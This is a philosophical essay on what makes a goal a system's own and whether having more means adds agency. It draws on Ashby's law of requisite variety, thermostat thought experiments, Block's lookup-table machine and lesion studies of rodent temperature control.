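López-Díaz and Gershenson group the 2009 definition with Ashby's work and call both too permissive. They object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, although the norms behind their persistence have different origins. This objection is fair against a definition that requires only stability, but it fits the 2009 definition poorly because that definition already requires the norm to come from within the system. The demand for anticipation does add a requirement, though.

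### Bedau and the value of the end

Bedau also thinks that the marble and the pendulum lack something that no extra machinery could supply. He thinks the missing thing is value rather than self-maintenance, since a system has a real goal only if its behaviour is of value to something.

One of his reasons is that the examples differ in who benefits. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, a steam engine's governor benefits the people who use the engine, and a pendulum's coming to rest need not benefit anyone.

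Bedau also tests the idea by adding value to a system that lacks a goal. His example is an animal with an organ like a marble in a bowl. When the marble is at the bottom, the animal is upright, so the organ gives it a sense of balance. The marble rolls as marbles always do, but it is now part of a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that the animal's complexity doesn't make the difference, because a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would need to have a goal.

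On Bedau's account, something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests of its own, regardless of how anyone else values it. Water is good for a plant in this sense. It also keeps the whirlpool in a draining bath going, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which can't be better or worse off. Bedau doesn't offer a theory to explain the difference. The 2009 definition partly explains it, since a plant regulates its interactions with its surroundings and a whirlpool doesn't.

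When Bedau says that goals depend on value, he means benefit, not moral value. This is his reply to critics who might object that values are not facts about nature, so goals that depend on them can't be either. Biologists can discover whether a plant is healthy, and most people find claims about health less controversial than claims about justice.

The two views differ on the thermostat. Bedau counts benefit to users, so a thermostat can have a real goal. He even allows that it may be enough for someone to have believed or intended that the system would be of value. Barandiaran and colleagues would say that the benefit has to go to the system that acts. Bedau presents value as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal, and his account is about goals in general, so someone could accept it and still say that an agent must itself benefit.

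### Can things be good or bad for a thermostat?

Philosophers disagree about whether a thermostat could benefit from anything. Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls it a central dogma of environmental ethics that organisms, unlike artefacts, have interests that deserve moral consideration. In 2013, he and Ronald Sandler argued that this distinction is very hard to defend.

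Basl and Sandler begin with organisms that can't feel anything, such as maple trees. They use natural selection to explain why acid rain is still bad for a maple. Flowers make nectar because nectar brought pollinators to their ancestors, so attracting pollinators is what nectar is for. Parts with this kind of history give the whole plant goals, and whatever helps or hinders those goals is good or bad for the plant. But people also select the parts of a thermostat for what they do, so if a history of selection is enough to give a maple goals, it seems to be enough for a thermostat too.

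Basl and Sandler then look for a difference that would save the maple and exclude the thermostat.

- They say that pointing out that the maple is alive begs the question unless someone explains why life matters here.
- Responding to threats doesn't separate the two, since a computer speeds up its fan when it gets hot and isolates infected files.
- Someone might say that an artefact's goals really belong to its designer. They answer with parents who use genes and upbringing to make their child want to be a musician. The parents explain the goal, but it is the child who has it.
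- Nor does it matter that people make artefacts in order to use them. People bred dogs to catch rats, and a broken leg is still bad for the dog.

They conclude that artefacts have a good of their own if selection gives organisms theirs. For example, sitting in water would still be bad for a cast-iron pan if humans died out.

The argument is strong against the idea that a designed system can't have a good of its own. It is weaker against the 2009 definition, which excludes the thermostat for another reason. A cell needs food because it has to keep rebuilding itself. A computer's fan protects the computer, but the computer can sit switched off for a year and start again.

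Basl and Sandler accept that a flower that formed by pure chance, even one identical to an ordinary flower, would have no goals and no good, because nothing selected its parts. For Barandiaran and Rama, norms come from how a system maintains itself now, so darkness would be as bad for this flower as for any other. Their answer seems right, but selection explains nectar better. Attracting pollinators helps a plant reproduce but does little to keep it alive, so a norm based only on the plant's own upkeep would give it no reason to make nectar.

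These answers affect what could have moral standing. If having a good requires self-maintenance, a bacterium has one and a thermostat doesn't, so smashing a thermostat can wrong only its owner. If selection is enough, both have one. Basl and Sandler don't infer that people owe thermostats anything, because they think having a good is necessary but not sufficient for moral consideration. Still, on their view, anyone who thinks a bacterium's good deserves weight simply because it is a good has the same reason to give weight to a thermostat's.

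Synthetic organisms make the choice harder to avoid, because they are both designed and alive. According to a book review from EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, Bedau and the biophysicist Ben Larson think such organisms should receive the same moral consideration as other living things. The 2009 definition also supports treating them like other living things when judging agency, because a designed cell that kept itself going would have norms of its own.

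### A machine that keeps itself going

If self-maintenance is what matters, someone could build it into a machine. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this, saying that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that the network could consist of patterns of brain activity or social habits instead of chemical reactions. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that this approach can show that groups and combinations of people and machines are autonomous agents.

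Vernon and colleagues distinguish behavioural autonomy, which includes setting goals and coping without human assistance, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns the internal organisation that keeps a system in existence. A machine can have a lot of behavioural autonomy without any constitutive autonomy, so a robot that works for months without help is not necessarily close to meeting the conditions.

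It is harder to say how little a system needs for a goal to be its own. Suppose a thermostat in a mountain hut runs on a battery that fails below 10 degrees. The furnace keeps the battery warm, the battery powers the switch, and the switch runs the furnace. Each process depends on another and stops without it, so the heating system seems to meet the wording of the definition. It would be odd if replacing a mains cable with a battery could create an agent. Even if it did, the system's own norm would be to stay above 10 degrees, and the 68 degrees set on the dial would still be the goal of whoever set it.

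Defenders could require a system to make its own parts, as Barandiaran and Rama say living things do. This excludes the hut, because the furnace doesn't make the battery, but it also excludes most of the non-living agents that the 2009 definition was meant to allow. In a note, Barandiaran and colleagues suggest instead that the regulation must involve the system as a whole, because a part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the system's state acts on the system like an outside constraint. The switch in the hut is such a part, but a reflex is too, and the mechanism that sends a bacterium towards a chemical it can't digest might be as well.

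### Did natural selection choose the organism's goals?

Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, raises a similar problem for organisms in general. He argues that if natural selection shaped the mechanism that makes a bacterium swim towards food, the bacterium causes its behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does, because the real cause is whatever designed the mechanism.

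He writes behaviour as a function, *B* = *f*(*Γ*), where *Γ* is everything the organism senses and *B* is what it does. If a computer could calculate *f*, then *f* amounts to a list of commands of the form "if you sense this, do that". Natural selection could have produced the whole list in advance. The argument still applies to flexible behaviour, because the list can contain different commands for different environments. It also still applies even though all the commands serve survival, since the parts of a lawnmower also serve one purpose.

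Defenders of the 2009 view can answer that a mechanism's origin doesn't settle whose norm it serves. Selection may explain why a bacterium swims as it does, but it is the bacterium that starves if the swimming fails. A lawnmower that misses half the lawn is no worse off. Basl and Sandler's example of the young musician supports the first point, since a goal can belong to someone even if others gave it to them. But the example alone would allow the lawnmower's goal to count as its own, so the defence also needs the claim that the system itself is worse off when it fails.

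This deals with whose goal it is, but Desmond is asking who causes the behaviour. Making the swimming depend on metabolism doesn't fully answer him, because the state of the metabolism could be one more input to *f*. He proposes that an organism does act as an agent when its inherited goals leave open what to do, so that it has to weigh several goals and settle on a course itself. On this view, agency requires having several possible courses of action, but having them isn't enough, because the house controller also balances warmth against cost, in a way its designers decided in advance.

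### A threshold without degrees?

The three conditions determine only whether a system is an agent. A bacterium and a human both meet them, while the thermostat and the house controller both fail to, so the definition alone does not rank the members of either pair by degree of agency.

Barandiaran and colleagues say that normativity can be stronger or weaker, and that agency becomes more complex as an organism interacts with space and time in more complex ways. A bacterium detects only whether a concentration is rising or falling, and has no access to its own movement through space. Honey bees may find their way back to the hive by restoring a series of remembered views in order. Some insects, birds and mammals also use distances, and humans can think about space and time in symbols. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes a similar progression from self-maintaining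 protocells to human autonomy.

López-Díaz and Gershenson order organisations by removing relations one at a time from a diagram of a self-producing system. One organisation ranks below another if removing relations from the second produces the first. Some pairs can't be ranked against each other, and the ordering doesn't represent the history of evolution or a steady rise in complexity.

These replies do supply degrees, but the degrees don't measure how far a goal is the system's own, and it is hard to see what would. If having more at stake made a system more of an agent, an organism that died whenever its temperature changed by one degree would outrank one that could tolerate a change of twenty. So the view works better as a threshold, with some other quantity used to rank the systems above it. That quantity could include the range of an organism's means. A thermostat would fall below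 the threshold, so a second heater would add nothing to its agency, but a bacterium might still gain some from being able to live on a second kind of food.

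## Whether a further means adds agency or only reliability

A bacterium that can live on two kinds of food is less likely to starve than one that can live on only one. This doesn't show that the bacterium is more of an agent, because a spare part makes almost any system less likely to fail.

### The redundancy objection

Suppose a heater works on nine cold evenings in ten. Someone installs a second, equally reliable heater that starts whenever the first one fails. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the chance of a warm room rises from 0.90 to 0.99. A third such heater would raise it to 0.999. But nothing about how the system pursues warmth seems to have changed, since each heater comes on when its own condition is met.

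The owner could also have replaced the old heater with one that works on 99 evenings in 100. The room would be warm just as often, and few people would say that a well-made heater is more of an agent than a badly made one. If the second heater does no more for the system than better workmanship would, it shouldn't make the system more of an agent either.

The size of the benefit depends on the wiring. Suppose both heaters share a fuse that blows on 5% of evenings, and separate faults bring each heater's total failure rate to 10%. Then both fail on about 5.3% of evenings, and the chance of a warm room is only about 0.947. Giving each heater its own fuse could make their failures independent again, but it would be strange if that made the system more of an agent.

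An agent can also pursue a goal without reaching it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent crossing a grid may miss its goal and still act sensibly, given its mistaken beliefs about the grid. The researchers therefore decoded a language model's picture of the grid from its internal activity so they could judge its moves against it. By this standard, an agent that fails because its beliefs are wrong can be as goal-directed as one that succeeds.

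Someone who measures agency by how well a system holds its end state can accept that reliability is part of agency. But they must then attribute as much agency to the well-made heater as to the pair.

### What more responses can achieve

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby, who built the homeostat, worked out what a regulator gains from having more responses. He treats regulation as a game between a disturbance and a regulator, played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance determines the row, and the regulator responds to that row by selecting a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome.

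Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always made the same response would let every disturbance through. With *r* rows and *c* columns, the regulator then can't confine the outcomes to fewer than *r*/*c*. Each column can supply a given outcome for only one row, so *c* columns can supply it for at most *c* rows. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. If *V* stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, it says that

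*V*<sub>outcomes</sub> ≥ *V*<sub>disturbances</sub> − *V*<sub>responses</sub>.

For example, suppose that twelve kinds of weather would leave an unheated house at twelve different temperatures, from 57 to 68 degrees. Each setting of the heater adds a fixed number of degrees. With only one setting, the house can still end up at twelve different temperatures. Three settings can reduce the twelve to four, if they add 0, 4 and 8 degrees:

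| Unheated house | Heating added | Heated house |
|---|---|---|
| 57, 58, 59, 60 | 8 | 65, 66, 67, 68 |
| 61, 62, 63, 64 | 4 | 65, 66, 67, 68 |
| 65, 66, 67, 68 | 0 | 65, 66, 67, 68 |

With twelve settings, which add from 0 to 11 degrees, the house can always end up at 68. The twelve disturbances come to about 3.58 bits and the three settings to about 1.58. The difference is 2 bits, or four outcomes.

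The law limits how well a regulator can do, but a regulator may do much worse. Settings that add 0, 1 and 2 degrees can also confine the house to four temperatures, but those temperatures (59, 62, 65 and 68) are much further apart. If all three settings add the same amount, the house still has twelve possible temperatures. Likewise, a second heater that is identical to the first and used only in its place adds a column that duplicates an existing one. It helps only if the first heater's failure counts as a disturbance, because the two columns then differ in the row for that failure.

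A regulator also has to tell disturbances apart to use its responses well. The thermostat in Ashby's water bath can respond to a cold flask only once the water has begun to cool. The better such a regulator holds the temperature, the less information the temperature carries about disturbances, so Ashby concludes that this kind of regulator can never be perfect.

Passive protection may reduce the number of responses a system needs. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing, whereas a fencer without armour has to parry each thrust. Ashby accounts for this by letting each outcome appear *k* times in a column, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes to *r*/(*kc*). If insulation made the twelve kinds of weather leave the house at only six temperatures, with two kinds of weather for each, three settings could confine it to two temperatures. Insulation would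 lower the limit as much as doubling the number of settings would. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the example of a bacterium, which can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet this is normally enough for it to find food and escape poison in complicated surroundings.

Ashby's law shows that having more means can raise the limit on a system's control. He says the law doesn't depend on experiment, because it follows from how outcomes can be arranged in a table. The law doesn't imply anything about agency. In one of his examples, a camera needs at least twenty settings to photograph twenty subjects that differ in distance and brightness. The extra settings give the photographer more control without making the camera more of an agent. Ashby also assumes throughout the book that something outside the theory has already fixed the regulator's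 goal.

### Counting means

For Bennett's purposes, a heater with a continuous dial has only one means to its goal. The dial's settings belong together under the same proviso that makes the chameleon's tongue movements one kind, because they differ only in the values of a small number of parameters, in this case one. If each setting counted as a means, replacing an on-off switch with a dial would give the heater infinitely many. Two identical heaters also count as one means, since they differ only in where they stand. Ashby has good reason to count settings separately, since each has a different effect on the room.

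The proviso is harder to apply to the house controller's heater, blinds and windows. One could describe them as a single mechanism that "burns gas, raises the blinds or opens the windows", or number them 1, 2 and 3 and say that they differ in only one parameter, the device number. But the same trick would turn an animal's running, climbing and digging into one kind of movement. A single mechanistic generalisation would then cover any behaviour, so nothing could meet the unity condition.

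Bennett could exclude the device number by requiring a rule for how the behaviour changes as the parameter changes. Someone who has seen a dial at settings 2 and 4 can roughly predict what setting 3 will do, but having seen devices 1 and 3 doesn't help them predict what device 2 will do. This requirement fits Bennett's own test that an explanation must be able to support a prediction. The description "burns gas or raises the blinds" also fails, because watching the furnace doesn't show how the blinds work.

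With this addition, the proviso settles the cases of the dial, the identical heaters and the artificial combinations, but it leaves open how many parameters count as "a small number". A robot arm with six joints can reach a cup from any side by changing six angles, and Bennett gives no figure for deciding whether this is one means or many. Running and digging are both patterns of muscle tension over time, so they too differ in the values of parameters, though in a great many of them.

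Another option is to measure how similar the outputs are instead of counting them. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, a post that proposes scores for how well a goal explains a program's behaviour, suggests that if actions are directions 5 degrees apart, predicting the direction next to the right one should count as a smaller mistake than predicting the opposite one. In the same way, 72 such directions could count as far fewer than 72 means. But a commenter objects that the post's formulas contain arbitrary choices, so they are only rough stand-ins for the intended ideas. A measure of similarity between means would face the same problem, because a heater and a raised blind may have nearly the same effect on the room while working in very different ways.

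The appropriate count depends on what someone wants to know.

| System | Devices that can fail separately | Settings with different effects | Kinds of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heater with a 12-position dial | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Two identical on-off heaters, never on together | 2 | 2 (off and on) | 1 |
| Heater, blinds and windows, each with two positions | 3 | Up to 8 | 3 |

Reliability depends on how many devices can fail separately. Ashby's limit depends on how many settings have different effects, and Bennett's argument depends on something closer to the number of kinds of process. The dial heater has fewer devices than the pair of heaters but more settings, so "more means, more agency" could rank either one higher, depending on what counts as a means.

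### Three controllers with the same success rate

To separate the number of means from how a system uses them, imagine three controllers, each with a gas furnace and an electric heater. Each device works on 90% of evenings, independently of the other, and each controller switches to the second device if the first fails. So all three keep the room warm on 99% of evenings.

- The first controller holds the electric heater as a spare and always starts with the furnace.
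- The second selects its means. It compares what the two devices would cost that evening and starts with the cheaper one.
- The third acquired its means. It began with five unlabelled outputs, tried them, and found that two of them warm the room. It starts with whichever has worked better lately, and on mild afternoons it tries the others again.

A record of whether the room was warm might not be enough to tell the three controllers apart on ordinary evenings. But suppose that the cost of running each device for an evening varies independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 dollar. Ignoring failures, the average cost with the first controller is 50 cents, and would be the same if it had nine devices in reserve. The second controller uses the cheaper of two devices, so its average cost is about 33 cents. With *n* devices, the average would be 1/(*n* + 1) dollars, or 25 cents with three and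 about 9 cents with ten. The third controller's average cost is 50 cents, because it has learned only what warms the room.

A further means therefore lowers the cost only for the controller that selects which device to use. The savings also shrink, from about 17 cents for the second device to about 8 cents for the third.

Other changes separate the controllers in different ways.

| Change | Spare means | Selected means | Acquired means |
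|---|---|---|---|
| Gas becomes dearer than electricity | Still starts with gas | Starts with electricity | Does not respond to the price |
| The furnace begins to give off fumes | Still starts with gas | Responds only if its comparison includes fumes | Does not respond to the fumes |
| Someone swaps the furnace for a cooling device | Still starts with that device | Still starts with it when its listed cost is lower | Learns to stop using it |
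| Someone connects a heat pump to an unused output | Never uses it | Uses it only after someone enters its figures | Finds it and may use it |

The number of means can't explain these differences, because each controller starts with two that work. The second controller responds to costs because it compares them, and the third responds to changed effects because it keeps learning. The fumes example shows that a controller's choice is only as good as the comparison it makes. The entropy-based measure of goal-directedness gave a similar result, since the house controller's choice between blinds and heater counted toward goal-directedness only when the goal included cost.

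Comparing requires more than one option, but the options need not be separate devices. For a thermostat with one furnace, they can be different times to start it.

Someone who accepts the redundancy objection might reply that selecting and learning also only improve control. Ashby's theory allows a target with several parts. For example, a thermostat may have to keep the temperature between 36 and 37 °C and recover from a 10-degree displacement within a minute. A low fuel bill could be another part. On this description, the second controller controls two quantities instead of one, and the third controls the same quantity against more kinds of disturbance. This description is accurate, so anyone who thinks selection adds more than control must find the addition in how the system selects, because Ashby's theory already covers how well it selects.

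### Several means as evidence of a goal

The best defence of the argument from several means is that having them is evidence that the goal organises the behaviour, so that the parts work as they do because this serves the goal. This defence drops the claim that each means adds some agency.

Suppose an investigator finds an unfamiliar machine and thinks the odds are 100 to 1 against its parts being there to keep the room warm. A part put there for warmth is certain to warm the room when it gets cold, while a part put there for some unrelated reason has a one-in-ten chance of doing so. If she finds one part that does this, the odds against fall to 10 to 1. A second, independent part makes the odds even, and a third makes them 10 to 1 in favour. Her confidence has grown a great deal, though the machine is the same as before.

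A second means can also show which goal the system has. If a machine has only a gas furnace, its goal could be to keep the room warm or just to burn gas on cold evenings. If it switches to an electric heater when the furnace fails, then of these two goals, only keeping the room warm explains the switch.

This defence of treating several means as a sign of a goal works well, especially for an animal whose nervous system nobody has fully traced, but less well for systems that people already understand. A second identical heater is weak evidence, because whatever explains the first may explain its copy too. Once we know that the owner installed a back-up heater to keep the room warm, counting heaters adds no evidence of that purpose. A magnet under a pendulum gives it a second restoring force, but nobody who understands the device takes this as a sign that the pendulum is trying to hang straight.

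### The view that only selection counts

The strongest rival view is that a further means adds agency only if the system compares it with the others. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* requires an agent to model the world and evaluate alternative actions. It gives the example of someone who can walk to campus or take the bus. She thinks the chance of rain is 0.8. She values getting wet at −10 and the exercise at 5, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and 5 if it doesn't. The expected value of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so she should take the bus if its expected value is higher than −3.

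To compare her possible actions, she makes a copy of her model of the situation for each one and works out what would happen in it. If she could also cycle, she would need another copy, so a further option adds to her deliberation. A back-up heater adds no deliberation if no part of the system evaluates it.

The paper cites experiments by Kulakova and colleagues (2017), who found that people's sense of agency is strongest when they have alternative actions that lead to distinct outcomes. This gives the view only limited support, because feeling more in control is different from being more of an agent. Also, the alternatives in those experiments led to different outcomes, whereas two heaters both warm the room, so the result may be better evidence that a choice of ends adds agency than that a choice of means does. The paper allows that other fields may need other concepts of agency.

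The view does answer the redundancy objection. A spare heater adds only reliability, but a second option that the system evaluates lets it compare options. It is less clear what a tenth option adds, since the system could already compare nine.

### A table that selects without comparing

A house controller that looks up its choices in a table can use the best device every time without comparing anything, because its makers worked out the answers beforehand.

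Ned Block described a more ambitious version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). His programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this search after each reply. The machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every answer. He compares it with Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other.

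Block thinks a machine's intelligence would belong to the machine, rather than to its makers, if they gave it general methods for learning and solving problems. Likewise, the makers of a heating controller that predicts and compares gave it a method instead of supplying the answers, as the makers of the table did.

Block's conclusion is about intelligence, so applying it to agency takes a further step. The conclusion itself is also disputed. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. A 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, describes its author's paper against the possibility of a memorising machine that passes the Turing test, in which a computer must converse indistinguishably from a person. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* argues that no realistic agent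 in a complex environment could rely on a lookup table, since it would need an entry for every variation in weather, buses, timing and goals. But this doesn't rule out a lookup table for a house, since one with 100,000 entries would fit easily in a cheap memory chip.

Perhaps a good enough table contains a model of the world after all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind for any system that can pursue a wide range of goals with several steps. They give the system goals that it can achieve in either of two ways and see which one it pursues. If a controller could succeed either by lighting the heater or by raising the blinds, for example, its choice would be evidence of which is more likely to work. From many such choices, they can estimate the probability *P* that an action will have a certain result, with an error of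 at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

*n* is the largest number of steps in the goals, and the system's chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. If a heater starts with probability 0.9 and *δ* is 0.1, goals of up to 21 steps are enough to estimate that probability to within 0.1, and goals of up to 2,001 steps are enough to estimate it to within 0.01. The proof assumes that the system can observe everything relevant and doesn't choose at random, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where these assumptions don't hold.

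The theorem doesn't depend on how the system works, so it would apply to an enormous table that was good at enough goals. But it shows only that an investigator could recover a model from the table's choices, not that the table would consult the model or compare anything. The theorem also doesn't cover the house controller's table, which has entries for only one goal. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover a useful estimate of these probabilities from the choices of a system that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if it is the best possible at achieving them.

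Someone who holds that only selection counts could accept the table, since its makers entered the device they found best for each set of conditions. But selection would then be no more than good control of warmth and cost, which would leave the redundancy objection unanswered. If the system must compare the devices itself, the table does not count, however good the resulting choices are.

The second position is more plausible, because comparing makes a difference when a new means becomes available. A controller that compares could start using a heat pump once someone entered the pump's figures, but a controller that relies on a table could not use it until the table's makers revised the entries.

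## Evidence from living bodies: temperature control and regrowth

A cold mammal seems to choose well among its ways of keeping warm. It usually tries those that use little energy before those that use more, and it rarely heats and cools itself at once. A house controller that compares its devices would behave like this, but so might a set of separate thermostats with well-chosen settings. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mammal, so physiologists have tried to find out which of these systems a mammal resembles by damaging parts of the brain, removing a source of heat and measuring when each response starts.

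### How a mammal keeps warm

Romanovsky (2007), in *Thermoregulation*, distinguishes the temperature of the body's core from that of its shell, which is mainly the skin. Different combinations of the two temperatures trigger different responses to cold.

| Means | How it helps | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to warmth | Changes the animal's surroundings | Mostly the temperature of the skin |
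| Narrowing the skin's blood vessels | Less heat leaves through the skin | A combination of skin and core temperature |
| Heat from brown fat, a tissue specialised for producing it | Adds heat, at a high cost in energy | Its own combination, usually after the vessels narrow |
| Shivering | Adds heat through muscle contractions, also at a high cost | Its own combination, usually after the vessels narrow |

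Behaviour depends more on skin temperature because an animal can often move out of the cold before its core cools. Internal responses that use a lot of energy or water often start only once the core temperature is changing, either because moving didn't help or because the animal had something else to do. Skin temperature also matters more in small animals, which cool quickly.

Engineers call a signal like skin temperature feedforward, because it lets a system respond to a disturbance before the regulated quantity changes. An animal that leaves a draught while its core is still warm has no error in core temperature to correct. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, observe that the physiologists Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon understood regulation broadly, and that the cyberneticists narrowed it to negative feedback. The narrower notion excludes feedforward responses,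 which are a good part of how a mammal keeps warm.

### Regulation without a coordinator

Romanovsky thinks the brain controls body temperature through several independent loops, each running from its own set of temperature sensors to its own response. He rejects an older model in which a network in the brain combines temperatures from all over the body, compares the result with a set point and sends signals to the muscles, fat and blood vessels. Nobody has found this coordinating network, and each response has its own nerve pathway. Romanovsky largely follows the physiologist Kobayashi, who proposed that a sensory neuron fires when it reaches its threshold temperature and passes a signal through other neurons to the cells that respond. On this account, no part of the brain needs to calculate an average temperature.

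Romanovsky's main evidence is that the thresholds can move separately. When a large dose of bacterial toxin sends a rat into shock, the brain temperature at which it starts to produce extra heat falls by about 2 °C, but the temperature at which the blood vessels in its tail widen to release heat falls by at most a few tenths of a degree. If one set point governed both responses, the thresholds should have moved together.

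Critics reply that a rat in shock has to keep its vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it can't use them to control temperature. Romanovsky answers that a response can have a good reason and still show that the thresholds are independent. This is only partly convincing, because if the need to maintain blood pressure is keeping the vessels narrow, we can't infer from their threshold what a central temperature controller would have done. But he also cites other cases in which thresholds changed independently.

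Separate loops can look coordinated because each one changes the temperature that the others respond to. Suppose, with invented figures, that the skin vessels narrow when the core falls to 36.9 °C, brown fat starts producing heat at 36.7 °C and shivering starts at 36.5 °C. On a cool day, narrowing the vessels may hold the core at 36.8 °C, so nothing else starts. On a colder day, the core falls to 36.7 °C and brown fat starts too. The animal shivers only if the core still falls to 36.5 °C. It therefore uses the less demanding responses first, although no part of it has compared how demanding they are.

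This arrangement closely resembles the thermostat with a back-up heater that starts at 62 degrees. On Romanovsky's account, the internal responses are therefore spare means, although they come in a sensible order. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* (2022) relates the sensitivity of each loop to its metabolic cost and describes a hypothesis that the loops evolved one at a time. The order may therefore come from natural selection, as the order in a fixed switching rule comes from a designer who compared the options in advance.

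Romanovsky would also drop the term "set point" for body temperature, because it suggests a reference signal that the body doesn't have. He prefers "balance point", meaning the body temperature that results from all the loops acting together.

*Temperature modulates PVN pre-sympathetic neurones via transient receptor potential ion channels* (2023) calls it a longstanding, unresolved question whether the brain coordinates these responses through a central integrator or independent loops. Romanovsky reports that the same class of warm-sensitive neurons starts the internal responses to both heat and cold. When these neurons become more active, the body sheds heat, and when they become less active, it conserves or produces heat. Because one cell can't become more and less active at the same time, this arrangement could help stop the body from heating and cooling itself at once. Sharing these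 neurons makes the loops more closely connected than a furnace and an electric heater with separate switches.

### Rats that could no longer warm themselves

Most of these neurons' influence on temperature comes from the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. In *Neural Substrate of Cold-Seeking Behavior in Endotoxin Shock*, Almeida, Steiner and colleagues (2006) destroyed this area on both sides of the brain in rats. The rats could no longer defend their temperature internally against mild cold (*P* < 0.001) or moderate heat (*P* = 0.003). They warmed so much in the heat that the researchers cut the exposure from two hours to one to avoid heat stroke.

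A single injury therefore disabled the internal responses together, but it didn't stop the rats from going somewhere warmer or cooler. Romanovsky, a co-author of the study, reports that six different tests showed that seeking warmth or cold does not require an intact preoptic area. In 1970, Satinoff and Rutstein had similarly found that rats with damage in this part of the brain lost internal control of their temperature but still worked to get heat.

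Rats have to learn to work for heat. Purdue University Fort Wayne's *Weiss and Laties (1961)* describes how Weiss and Laties taught rats in a cold chamber to press a lever for short bursts of heat from an infrared lamp. Most of the rats didn't press at first, although one began almost immediately. This is the clearest example of a learned means in the evidence on temperature, since rats don't inherit a response to levers and they keep pressing because pressing has warmed them. The 1970 result shows that a rat can use such a learned means even after losing its inherited ones.

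In a later study, *Cold-Induced Thermogenesis and Inflammation-Associated Cold-Seeking Behavior Are Represented by Different Dorsomedial Hypothalamic Sites* (2017), researchers restrained rats so that the animals could use only their internal responses, kept the air at about 28 °C for 90 minutes, and then cooled it to between 7 and 10 °C over two hours or more. By comparing rats with damage in different places, they found that heat production in the cold depends on a different part of the dorsomedial hypothalamus from the one that drives cold-seeking during inflammation.

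Rats can avoid heat and cold without the brain's usual route for detailed sensations of temperature. *The lateral parabrachial nucleus, but not the thalamus, mediates thermosensory pathways* (2017) reports that rats avoided heat and cold as before after researchers destroyed the areas of the thalamus that receive most of the signals for these sensations from the spinal cord. The signals that guided the rats passed through another structure, the lateral parabrachial nucleus.

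Other findings make the separation less clear. In *Effects of lesions in central thermosensitive areas on thermoregulatory responses in rat*, Roberts and Martin (1977) found that damage around the preoptic area greatly reduced or abolished one behaviour, lying stretched out in the heat. *Physiological and Behavioral Mechanisms of Thermoregulation in Mammals*, a 2021 review, argues that the area must have a role in behaviour because stimulating it is enough to produce several kinds of temperature-regulating behaviour.

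The review also warns that large lesions can mislead, because they destroy many kinds of cell at once. Unselective damage to the arcuate nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, makes rats overeat and become obese, but removing just one type of cell there makes mice starve. A researcher who had only the first result would draw the wrong conclusion about those cells.

These results are compatible if more than one brain pathway can produce the behaviour. Animals with lesions in the preoptic area can still seek warmth, and stimulating the area can drive such behaviour. A healthy rat may therefore coordinate its means of controlling temperature more than an injured rat needs to when using one of them.

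### Mice without heat from brown fat

Brown fat produces heat using a protein called UCP1. Cells normally use much of the energy from their fuel to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, but UCP1 lets brown fat cells release that energy as heat instead.

A normal mouse moved to a room at 5 °C shivers at first, because its brown fat can't yet produce enough heat. According to *Assessment of brown adipose tissue function*, Golozoubova, Hohtola and colleagues tracked this shivering by recording electrical activity in muscle, in *Only UCP1 can mediate adaptive nonshivering thermogenesis in the cold* (2001). Over four weeks, the activity fell until it was similar to that of mice kept comfortably warm. In mice that lacked UCP1, the protein brown fat uses to produce heat, it was still high after a month.

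According to Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 11.1*, mice without UCP1 can live at 4 °C with a metabolic rate four times their resting rate, and shivering seems to be their only source of extra heat. But they need time to adapt to the cold. *Npvf* reports that adults without UCP1 die within five hours if moved suddenly to 4 °C, and that newborns on two common genetic backgrounds can't survive their first days at about 23 °C.

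Shivering is a spare means of keeping warm in these mice. The muscles need no signal that brown fat has failed, because the body stays cold enough to keep them shivering. Independent loops could also explain why a normal mouse replaces shivering with heat from brown fat over four weeks, though this change might look more like selection. As brown fat becomes able to produce more heat, it keeps the body above the temperature at which shivering starts.

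Researchers disagree about whether mice without UCP1 also develop a new source of heat. *UCP1 is essential for adaptive adrenergic nonshivering thermogenesis* (2006) measured how much more oxygen mice used after an injection of norepinephrine, which makes brown fat produce heat. In mice without UCP1, living in the cold did not increase this response, so the paper concluded that no other protein could take over from UCP1. *UCP1-independent thermogenesis in white adipose tissue of cold-acclimated Ucp1-/-mice* (Ukropec, Anunciado and Ravussin, 2006) argued that cold-adapted mice without UCP1 do produce heat in another way, in their white fat.

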